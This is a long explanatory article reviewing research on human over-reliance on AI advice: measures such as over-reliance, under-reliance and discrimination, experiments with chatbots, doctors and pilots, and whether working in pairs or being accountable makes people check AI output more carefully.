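# Over-reliance on AI assistance in groups, and whether working together reduces it

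## What is over-reliance on AI, and how is it measured?

Over-reliance on AI means accepting AI output that is wrong. Examples include a doctor adopting a diagnostic program's mistaken diagnosis and a programmer pasting in chatbot code that has a security hole. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins, et al., 2025) describes lawyers who filed a court brief with six AI-generated citations to nonexistent cases.

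Organisations that use AI for serious decisions usually have a person accept or reject its recommendations. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) points to the European Union's AI Act, which calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. Such oversight does little good if the person accepts the AI's mistakes. One proposed remedy is to have two or three people judge the AI's output together. Testing whether this helps requires a measure that works for both individuals and groups, and some of the obvious measures are misleading.

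Psychologists studied the same failure in older machines, such as autopilots, and named it automation bias, which means using an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two resulting errors. A commission error is following a wrong instruction or recommendation, as when a driver enters a one-way street from the wrong end because the navigation app shows a turn there. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when someone sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spellchecker underlined nothing. An omission error killed a driver in 2016, when Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel.

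An experimenter can count both errors in the same way by treating the aid's silence as an answer, namely "nothing wrong here".

### Four measures

In a typical experiment, participants work through a set of cases for which the experimenter knows the right answers. For each case, they see the AI's answer and give their own final answer. Researchers use four numbers to describe what participants did.

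| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Over-reliance | wrong AI answers that the person adopts ÷ all wrong AI answers |
| Under-reliance | right AI answers that the person does not adopt ÷ all right AI answers |
| Overall reliance | final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases |
| Discrimination | share of right AI answers adopted − share of wrong AI answers adopted, in percentage points |

The formulas also apply when a group gives the final answer. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used the top three to compare groups with individuals on the task of predicting whether defendants would reoffend.

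Over-reliance and under-reliance have different denominators, so they need not add up to 100%, and either can change without the other. Overall reliance does not distinguish between them, so a person who follows every answer scores 100% whether the system is flawless or useless. Discrimination measures how much more often a person adopts right answers than wrong ones, so someone who adopts 90% of each scores zero.

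### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, the AI gets 80 right. A user working alone follows the AI in 72 of the 80 cases where it is right and 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. The same user then works with a partner and follows the AI in 60 of the 80 and 9 of the 20.

| | Alone | With a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 9 ÷ 20 = 45% |
| Under-reliance | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% | 20 ÷ 80 = 25% |
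| Overall reliance | 84 ÷ 100 = 84% | 69 ÷ 100 = 69% |
| Discrimination | 90 − 60 = 30 points | 75 − 45 = 30 points |
| Correct final answers | 72 + 8 = 80 | 60 + 11 = 71 |

With a partner, over-reliance fell by a quarter, but the pair got nine fewer cases right because its distrust of the AI grew as much for good answers as for bad ones. An experimenter who reported only the top row would miss this and conclude that the partner helped. Over-reliance can fall because people distrust the AI in general, even if they are no better at spotting its errors.

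The arithmetic behind the loss is simple. If *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right, then in a yes-or-no task

share correct = *p* × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − over-reliance).

When the AI is right in 80% of cases (*p* = 0.8), each point of under-reliance loses four times as many correct answers as a point of over-reliance. The partner's 15-point cut in over-reliance saved three cases, but the 15-point rise in under-reliance lost twelve. Trusting the AI less helps when the AI is wrong often enough. If it had been right in only 20 of the 100 cases, the same rates would have produced 50 correct answers alone and 59 with the partner.

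Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology about telling signals from noise, gives a more formal way to separate the two things. Berger and colleagues apply it to advice-taking. One quantity, *d′*, stands for the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Another, *c*, stands for the general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality, with negative values for people who lean towards accepting. Writing *z* for the function that turns a share into a position on the bell curve,

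*d′* = *z*(share of right advice followed) − *z*(share of wrong advice followed),

*c* = −½ × [*z*(share of right advice followed) + *z*(share of wrong advice followed)].

With these formulas, *c* for all 100 cases rises from −0.77 to −0.27 when the partner joins, so the user has become much less accepting. *d′* drops from 1.03 to 0.80, so discrimination is slightly worse on this scale, even though the difference in percentage points has not changed. This is a reason to look at the raw shares as well as any single index.

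Real experiments show the same pattern. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared several roles for an AI adviser and reports that a devil's advocate role lowered over-reliance and raised under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect from a more detailed display. Its 240 participants judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with help from an AI that was right on 75% of the listings. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with an explanation. People with the fuller display followed more of the right advice (77.4% against 67.8%) and overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). Their over-reliance was therefore about eight points higher, while discrimination hardly differed, at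 roughly 13 points against 12. Their accuracy was still higher (66.9% against 61.8%), because agreeing more often with an AI that is usually right produces more right answers. Accuracy alone would therefore have given the misleading impression that the display improved people's judgement.

### Heavy use is a different thing

A bookkeeper who lets an AI program sort every invoice uses AI constantly, but has not over-relied on it if the program sorts them all correctly. Ibrahim and colleagues use a separate term, over-dependence, for the long-run habit of substituting AI for one's own judgement and learning. Over-dependence may cause people to lose skills and can contribute to over-reliance, but either can occur without the other.

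Following an AI can be a good strategy even when its answer turns out to be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a hypothetical person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should follow the AI, yet the formula above counts this as over-reliance whenever the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld call such scoring outcome-graded. They prefer a strategy-graded standard, based on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person.

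In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare a person's performance with that of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information. They split the person's shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

The objection is a good reason not to blame a single user for a single mistake. It matters less when comparing people working alone with people working in groups. If both face the same cases with the same AI, they face the same unlucky cases, so a difference in outcomes is still some evidence about the effect of working together.

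### Why a matching answer does not prove influence

A person whose wrong answer matches the AI's may have taken it from the AI or made the same mistake unaided. People and AI often get the same cases wrong. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. They looked at cases where the AI was wrong and one person, working without it, had given a different answer. A second person, also working without AI, gave the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time. The formula for over-reliance would have counted all of these matches, even though the AI had not influenced the second person.

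The usual solution is to record the person's answer before revealing the AI's, and then let the person revise it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 of them used a procedure of this kind. When the recorded answer already agrees with the AI's, nothing about reliance follows. When it differs, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes:

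| Answer before seeing the AI's | AI's answer | Final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | incorrect self-reliance |

Guo and colleagues define the level of reliance as the probability that the final answer is the AI's, given that the AI's answer differs from the person's own (Pr(final = AI | AI ≠ own)).

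In the earlier example, the user working alone ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 12 of 20 cases. Recorded first answers might show that the user had already made the same mistake in eight of them. In the other 12 of the 20 cases, the user would have started with the right answer and given it up in four. Over-reliance would still be 60% by the broad formula, but the AI's answer would have changed the outcome in only 33% of the cases where the user started with the right answer.

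The same word thus covers two quantities, so figures from different experiments often cannot be compared directly. In Berger and colleagues' pooled data, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. By that measure, they look more prone to under-reliance than over-reliance.

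Experiments that use this method may understate how often ordinary users go along with a wrong answer, because participants must commit to an answer before they see any advice. That may leave them readier to defend their own answer than someone who opens a chatbot and reads its answer straight away.

All of these measures are harder to apply to chatbots. A chatbot's reply can run to several pages, part right and part wrong, and the user may exchange many messages with it, so there is no single moment of acceptance and no clear first answer. One alternative is to plant known errors in a text and record how the reader handles each statement. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats catching errors and leaving correct content alone as two separate parts of good checking. A reader who deletes half the text will catch many errors but also remove correct content. Other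 researchers measure how much AI material ends up in the finished work. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, for example, Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026) measure the share of code written by AI. This shows how much AI material was used, but not whether it was any good.

### How researchers put people together

"Working together" covers several arrangements, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect.

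In some experiments, the members of a group see the same case and the same AI answer, discuss them, and must agree on one final answer. Researchers then treat the group as a single decision-maker and can record its first answer as they would a person's. For example, in the trivia tournaments in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), each team agreed on a guess before seeing the guesses of its two AI teammates, and then settled on a final answer.

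Human redundancy means having two or more people do the same check, either at the same time (parallel) or one after the other (sequential). In the sequential form, it matters a good deal whether the second person can see the first person's decision. A second check is blinded if the person doing it has not seen the first result.

In other studies, two people make a joint product, such as a program or a design, with AI help throughout. Partners with a shared AI use one assistant and both see every exchange with it, while partners with personal AIs each have a separate assistant. The 12 pairs in *DuoSketch* (2026) used personal AIs, with a chatbot for each partner and one drawing canvas for both. Daryanto and colleagues compared shared and personal AI with a person working alone with an assistant, which is the baseline needed for any claim that working together helps.

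The way a group combines separate judgements into one decision also matters. Suppose two people each have the lone user's rates from the worked example, err independently, and can each veto the AI's answer. A wrong answer is then accepted only if both people accept it, so over-reliance drops from 60% to 36% (0.6 × 0.6). A right answer also needs both to accept it, so under-reliance rises from 10% to 19%. If every veto reverses the answer, the pair gets about 78 of the 100 cases right, slightly fewer than one person alone. If a veto only sends the case back for a closer look, the extra objections take time but need not reduce accuracy.

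That calculation assumes that people check as carefully in a group as they do alone. They may not, because of social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when working with others. A checker who knows that a colleague will read the same page may skim it, and if both skim, together they can catch fewer errors than one careful checker.

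## How often do people working alone follow wrong AI advice?

In the experiments described here, people working alone followed wrong AI advice between a fifth and four-fifths of the time. Much of that range comes from differences between the experiments, so a fair test compares a group with individuals who do the same task with the same AI.

### An early flight simulator

*Automation*, Skitka's 1990s report to NASA, describes an early experiment, funded by the agency, in which 80 undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and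 map were always accurate.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, or 65%. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

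The students guessed on average that the aid caught 81% of events, when it caught 94%, so blind faith does not explain why they followed it. With the aid, they responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The aid worked properly on 88 events, and its help there outweighed the mistakes it caused on the other 12.

### Recent experiments

Chatbots have made it easy to repeat this kind of test on ordinary reasoning. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used problems for which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

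In their first experiment, 121 people worked without AI and 238 could open a ChatGPT window beside each problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some problems and the tempting wrong answer on others, always with a short rationale. People opened the window on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones, a difference of only 13 points.

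Many people make these mistakes without AI, so the scores are a better guide to the chatbot's influence. People without AI solved 45.8% of the problems. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points lower than without AI. Shaw and Nave call the underlying behaviour, adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny, "cognitive surrender".

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. For some participants, the AI adviser was wrong in every one of the early conversations. When nobody told them the correct answers, it still persuaded them 48% of the time, and an adviser with a perfect record did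 no better, at 38%. Participants could tell good advisers from bad ones only when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. The unhelpful adviser then persuaded them 21% of the time, and the helpful one 67%.

The share of wrong AI answers that people adopt does not account for people who would have declined to answer without the AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, choosing questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the chatbot. In a later experiment, access to the chatbot cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76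 on a 100-point scale.

Professional training gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

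*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. These doctors ranked the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for doctors whose recommendations were unaltered. If the errors lowered accuracy only on the three altered cases, the gap on those cases was about 29 points.

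Every doctor in that trial had access to AI, so the trial could not test whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a study of 223 health professionals that compared the two. Wrong AI recommendations made them much less accurate than they were unaided.

The table shows how often people followed wrong advice in the experiments where this rate can be calculated, including the used-car study and the ten pooled datasets from the previous section.

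| Experiment | Own answer recorded first? | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka, instructions that the gauges or map contradicted | no | 65% |
| Shaw and Nave, when people opened the chatbot | no | 80% |
| Mishra and colleagues, overall verdict only | no | 56% |
| Mishra and colleagues, separate verdicts with explanations | no | 65% |
| Jones and colleagues, consistently wrong adviser, no feedback | yes | 48% |
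| Jones and colleagues, consistently wrong adviser, feedback | yes | 21% |
| Berger and colleagues, people who started with the right answer | yes | at most 20% |

The lower figures all come from experiments that recorded people's answers before showing them the AI's advice. This lets researchers exclude cases where someone had already made the same mistake as the AI, and it may also make people stick to their own view.

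### Why people go along with wrong advice

Someone who receives an AI's answer has to decide whether to check it, form their own view, and then choose between that view and the AI's. Over-reliance can begin at any of these steps.

The first obstacle is the cost of checking. A check is worth making only if

chance that the AI is wrong × chance of spotting the error × cost of the error > cost of the check.

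Suppose an AI gets 5% of insurance claims wrong, a clerk who checks would spot half of the errors, and each error costs £40. Checking a claim is then worth £1 of the clerk's time. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, a check is worth 20p. Better AI therefore gives people a good reason to look less closely, which makes each remaining error more likely to get through. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, as this reasoning predicts.

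Financial penalties for errors make people slightly more careful. In one experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants ten cents for a right answer, deducted ten cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for "don't know". Participants asked the chatbot for help on 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 without these incentives, and their correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. Under those rules, a guess makes money on average only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Yet people with the chatbot answered "don't know" just 8% of the time and lost about six cents a question on average, when answering "don't know" every time would have lost them nothing.

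People may have made that mistake partly because the answers sounded right. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, in which nearly 800 people judged skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Among laypeople, the explanations produced the largest gain in accuracy when the AI was right (about 13%) and the largest loss when it was wrong (about 21%). Jones and colleagues also found that a conversation with an AI persuaded people far more than its answer alone. Conversations differ from bare answers in several ways, so fluency may be only part of the reason. In another of their experiments, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. If that holds more widely, a colleague who objects to a chatbot's answer will tend to be less persuasive than the chatbot.

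People also follow wrong advice because they doubt their own knowledge. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, advisers arguing for the truth had an advantage over advisers arguing for a falsehood only when participants were already very confident of their answer. Someone who is unsure has little knowledge to test an argument against. Similarly, in the skin study, the doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. Accepting the answer then removes the doubt that might have led someone to check it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

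In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, time pressure barely changed how often people followed wrong AI answers. Participants given 30 seconds per problem followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 74.6% among those with unlimited time. Time pressure had a larger effect on scores without AI, which dropped from 46.9% to 32.6%. People in a hurry may well suspect the AI's answer but have no time to find a better one.

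The last cause is the belief that the aid is responsible for the job. Skitka's research group assumed that operators become less vigilant because they hand over part of the job to the automation. The missed events fit this idea, since students with a working alarm had less reason to keep watching the gauges. These students reported trying as hard as those without an aid, so if they had handed over the watching, they hadn't noticed. Other explanations also fit, such as that they had learned to wait for the aid's prompt. Responsibility is the least directly tested of these causes, but it matters a good deal for groups, because people might also think a human partner is doing the checking.

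### Good advice that people reject

A remedy that simply makes people more suspicious has a drawback, because people already reject a lot of good advice. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the AI's verdict was rejected in 30.5% of all cases. Participants rejected a correct verdict in 20.8% of cases and a wrong one in 9.7%, so a rejection was more than twice as likely to discard a right answer as a wrong one. This was only a little better than rejecting verdicts at random, which would have given a ratio of three to one because the AI was right three times out of four.

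Doctors can also fail to benefit from a strong system. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported a randomised trial with 50 doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives median scores of 76% for doctors with a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected good suggestions, or they may never have received them because they asked poor questions.

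Whether the AI's benefits outweigh the harm from over-reliance depends on how often the AI is right. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised scores by 25.2 points when it was right and lowered them by 14.3 when it was wrong, so the two effects cancel out if it is right about 36% of the time (14.3 ÷ (25.2 + 14.3)). A chatbot that was right more often than that would have raised the average score, even among people who accepted most of its mistakes. If the skin study's figures for laypeople are percentage points, the same calculation gives about 62% (21 ÷ (13 + 21)). A patient whose skin app is right less often than that may be worse off than a patient without one.

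### What helps a single user

One remedy for over-reliance is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer, for instance by requiring them to give their own answer first. Mishra and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance but demands more effort. The skin study supports having people answer first, since both doctors and laypeople deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming a view.

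In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues found no clear benefit from having doctors write their own analysis before seeing a chatbot's. In their trial with 70 American doctors, those who saw the chatbot's analysis first scored 85% and those who wrote their own first scored 82%, a difference within the range of chance. Doctors using only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first did better by about nine points. The researchers had not planted any errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so deferring to it usually helped. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens when the advice is wrong.

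Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system before it produced its own list of diagnoses. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. The AI had apparently drawn on the doctors' answers, so its agreement was weaker evidence that they were right. A user who wants an independent opinion could write down an answer first but leave it out of the prompt. Answering first also took longer. After the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions, it took 723 seconds per case, compared with 631 when the AI went first.

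Explanations are less promising as a way to catch errors. In the used-car experiment, they improved accuracy by raising the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. But people rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, which is not a reliable difference. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* similarly reports that showing doctors the model's reasoning did not undo the effect of its biased answers.

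A warning about a specific case seems to help more than a general one, because it shows people where to focus their effort. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. However, the signal requires running three more models on every case, and it will fail when those models make the same mistake as the chatbot.

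The largest improvement came from paying people for accuracy and telling them after each problem whether they were right. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, this combination raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, and the share of right answers that they followed from 87.6% to 92.2%. Over-reliance and under-reliance both fell, and the gap between how often people followed right answers and how often they followed wrong ones grew from about 8 percentage points to 35. Feedback probably contributed more than money, since feedback had a large effect in Jones and colleagues' experiments and money alone had a modest one in Marcoccia and colleagues'. Even with pay and feedback, people solved only 45.5% of the problems on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with the 64.2% they solved without it.

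Immediate feedback is rarely available at work, because if someone could supply the right answer straight away, there would be little need to ask the AI. An employer could still train staff on old cases with known answers, but none of these experiments tested whether the benefit lasts once the feedback stops.

The recent experiments support Skitka's result on wrong instructions, with different tasks and much more capable machines. They provide much less evidence about omission errors, because chatbot experiments nearly always give people an answer to judge. The comparison of 2.44 misses with 0.18 is still the clearest single-user baseline here for omission errors.

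## Does a human partner make people more careful with AI output?

Pay and instant feedback helped lone users reject more wrong AI answers, but people in most workplaces can't find out straight away whether they were right. Giving them a colleague to work with is easier. One proposal is that two people who share responsibility for an AI's output will judge it more critically than either would alone, even without special training or a set procedure.

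In a small experiment, student programmers working in pairs copied far less AI-written code than those working alone, which seems to suggest that a partner makes people more careful. But the experiment did not measure how many of the AI's mistakes the students missed. In a larger experiment, freelance workers whose use of AI was visible to an evaluator rejected more of its recommendations, but they did not get better at choosing which to reject, and their accuracy fell.

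### How a partner could help

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot to summarise a lease, and the summary gives the wrong notice period. A colleague working with her could help catch the mistake in several ways. If he can see her prompts and the chatbot's answers, she may check the lease to avoid looking careless. She may look for the notice clause beforehand because she expects him to ask where the period comes from. She may realise that part of the summary makes no sense as she explains it aloud. Or he may notice the mistake himself.

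These mechanisms require different things from the colleague. He can make her more careful just by having the chat on his screen, even if he knows nothing about leases. To correct the notice period, he has to read attentively and know the right one or look it up. An experiment that only compares one person with two can't separate these effects, so even a good result would not show whether the firm needs a shared chat window or a second expert.

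Working with a partner can also make people less careful. If two lawyers are checking a chatbot's answer about a lease, neither may read the lease if each assumes that the other has. To help reliably, a partner has to make people better at telling the chatbot's correct answers from its wrong ones, not just warier of it in general.

### An experiment with pairs of programmers

Daryanto and colleagues recruited 20 computer science students from one American university. The students signed up in pairs and already knew their partners. They worked remotely, in software that combined a code editor, a chat window and an AI assistant called Bob. Each student did three 17-minute coding tasks, each in a different arrangement, and the order varied between students.

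The students worked alone with the AI assistant, in pairs that shared one assistant, and in pairs where each partner had their own. Partners always shared a code editor and could talk to each other, and only one typed at a time.

The tasks resembled exercises on programming practice sites. One was to find pairs of items in a shopping basket whose prices added up exactly to the value of a gift card. Bob ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and was instructed to offer hints but not full solutions. It also offered hints unprompted when nobody had typed or spoken for five seconds, at most once every 20 seconds. Students who were still stuck could click on a line in Bob's to-do list to reveal the code for that line.

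| | Alone with AI | Pair, shared AI | Pair, personal AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 23.1% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for that share | 4.4% to 66.5% | 0.2% to 9.5% | 0.2% to 8.9% |
| Felt responsibility, out of 7 | 2.80 | 6.05 | 2.60 |
| AI suggestions taken up | 83.1% | 67.2% | 45.0% |
| How disruptive the AI felt, out of 7 | 6.01 | 2.71 | 6.18 |
| Subtasks completed, out of 3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

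The responsibility score comes from a single question about whether students felt responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions before applying them. The researchers counted a suggestion as taken up if students put it into their code, discussed it or asked a follow-up question about it.

Several students described the mechanisms the proposal relies on. One said that knowing someone could see the prompts was a reason to understand the code first instead of just pasting it in. Another felt some pressure not to look bad by "being reliant on AI when coding with another human". A third said that her partner caught mistakes she had not thought twice about.

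The differences in subtasks completed could have been due to chance, so Daryanto and colleagues describe performance as similar across the three arrangements. But a pair uses two people's time to do about as much as one student alone. That may be worthwhile for students, who also rated the paired sessions higher for learning, but an employer would want fewer errors in return for the extra time.

### Why the pairs used less AI code

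Feeling more responsible cannot explain the whole drop in AI code. Students with a partner and a personal AI felt no more responsible than students working alone (2.60 versus 2.80), but their share of AI code was as low as that of students who shared an AI with their partner. The drop also did not require partners to see each other's prompts, since students with personal AIs could not see them.

A simpler explanation is that students with a partner had someone else to ask. When students worked alone, 35% of their remarks were requests for information, such as what to do next, and only Bob could answer. In pairs, the figure was 12% to 14%. Partners may have given some of the help that lone students got from the AI. Pairs also talked roughly four times as much in the same 17 minutes, which left less time for the AI. Either explanation could be true even if pairs were no more careful with the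 AI's output.

The shared editor may have mattered too, because even when the chats were private, each student could see the partner paste in a block of code. The experiment had no condition in which partners could talk but not see each other's code, so it cannot separate the effect of being watched from the effect of talking.

The conversations contain some evidence of more careful thinking. Explanations of why a proposal would work made up 5.3% of remarks in pairs that shared an AI and 2.6% in pairs whose members each had their own. Students working alone gave no such explanations, but this means little because people rarely justify themselves aloud when no one else is there. The difference between the two kinds of pair suggests that sharing an AI gave partners more to reason about together. Remarks that accepted or acknowledged something were also more common in pairs, at 14% to 16% compared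 with 7% for students alone. Disagreements rose from about 1% to 3%, but that difference could be due to chance.

A larger problem is that the share of AI-written code is a poor measure of over-reliance. Daryanto and colleagues did not report how many of Bob's suggestions were wrong, or how many of the wrong ones students accepted. A pair could adopt a mistaken idea from one of Bob's hints, write the code themselves and still score 0%, because only lines taken whole from the AI counted. The take-up figures do not measure over-reliance well either, because a suggestion that students discussed and rejected counts the same as one they used.

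The size of the drop is also very uncertain. The data are compatible with lone students taking anything from 4% to 67% of their code from the AI. The direction of the effect is much more certain because every student worked in all three arrangements, and the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

One pair took 56% of its final code from the AI. With ten pairs, that one alone would bring a simple average to at least 5.6%, so the figures of 1.2% and 1.4% must be a statistical model's estimates for a typical pair. The two students in that pair hardly spoke to each other, and one of them attributed their use of the AI to habit. Daryanto and colleagues suggest that such partners may reinforce each other's reliance on AI. If so, pairing two heavy users could leave their reliance unchanged or increase it.

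Students also used more AI code and felt less responsible in the later tasks. The order of the arrangements varied, so this does not bias the comparison, but it raises doubt about how long a partner's influence lasts. The session took 90 minutes. Colleagues may work with the same assistant for months, and over that time they could tire of checking it or get used to each other's shortcuts.

*When Teams Embrace AI* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the proposal some weaker support. Nine pairs, mostly students of art, design or dance, used the image generator Midjourney to design a stage set inspired by a Dylan Thomas poem. Partners regularly asked for each other's opinion of the prompts and pictures. They saw the AI more as an efficient tool than as a collaborator, which the researchers take as a sign that human partners reduced their reliance on it. But nobody in the study worked alone,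 so the pairs can't be compared with individuals. A stage set also has no right answer, which makes it hard to say what over-reliance would look like.

### Does accountability make people check?

People might be more careful when they expect to answer for a decision, even if their partner contributes nothing. Psychologists began testing this on users of automated aids in the 1990s, with mixed results.

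Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) tested pilots trained on computerised cockpits in simulated flights where they could make both omission and commission errors. The experimenters made some pilots more accountable than others, but this had no reliable effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it against other information, and they made fewer errors.

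The link between feeling accountable and checking more is only a correlation, and the researchers found it by searching the data afterwards. It doesn't show that feeling accountable makes people more careful. Conscientious pilots may check more and also feel more accountable, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might not change much.

Marcoccia and colleagues report that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced over-reliance and commission errors in a later laboratory experiment, published in 2000 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. The experimenters' preferred explanation was that accountable people were more vigilant.

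*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports another positive result for accountability. Fifty-two students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task, with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. They may have become appropriately less willing to follow the worse aid, but confirming this would require knowing which recommendations they accepted, not just their total errors.

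Paying people for accuracy is in some ways like holding them accountable. In the film-detail experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with money at stake consulted the chatbot less and overrode its answers more often. The researchers did not record whether participants checked the answers elsewhere, so it is unclear whether they became more vigilant or just more suspicious. Suspicion alone would have raised their scores, because the chatbot was nearly always wrong on those questions.

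One possible reason for the mixed results is that professional pilots already carry a lot of responsibility. An experimenter's instruction may add little to their sense of duty, whereas a student in a laboratory starts with almost nothing at stake. If that is right, a partner should make more difference to people doing routine work that nobody normally checks than to surgeons or pilots. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of worker directly.

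The pilots' recollections also suggest a problem with asking for explanations after the fact. When they explained their decisions, they tended to remember cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A colleague who asks "did you check the gauge?" may therefore get a sincere yes from someone who did not, so it would be safer to ask to see the reading.

In laboratory studies, people are usually accountable to an experimenter, who has some authority over them. A partner is an equal who shares responsibility for the output and may be just as keen to finish. People could therefore find a partner's questions easier to answer honestly, but also easier to dismiss.

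### Who takes the blame?

Sharing responsibility could backfire if it leaves each person with less of it. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied how people divide blame for a mistake. Across four studies, about 1,800 participants read about a team that had made an error while processing bank loans, such as discriminating against certain applicants. The team consisted of either two people or one person and an AI, and the story didn't show which member was at fault. Participants then rated how responsible the human was, from 0 to 100.

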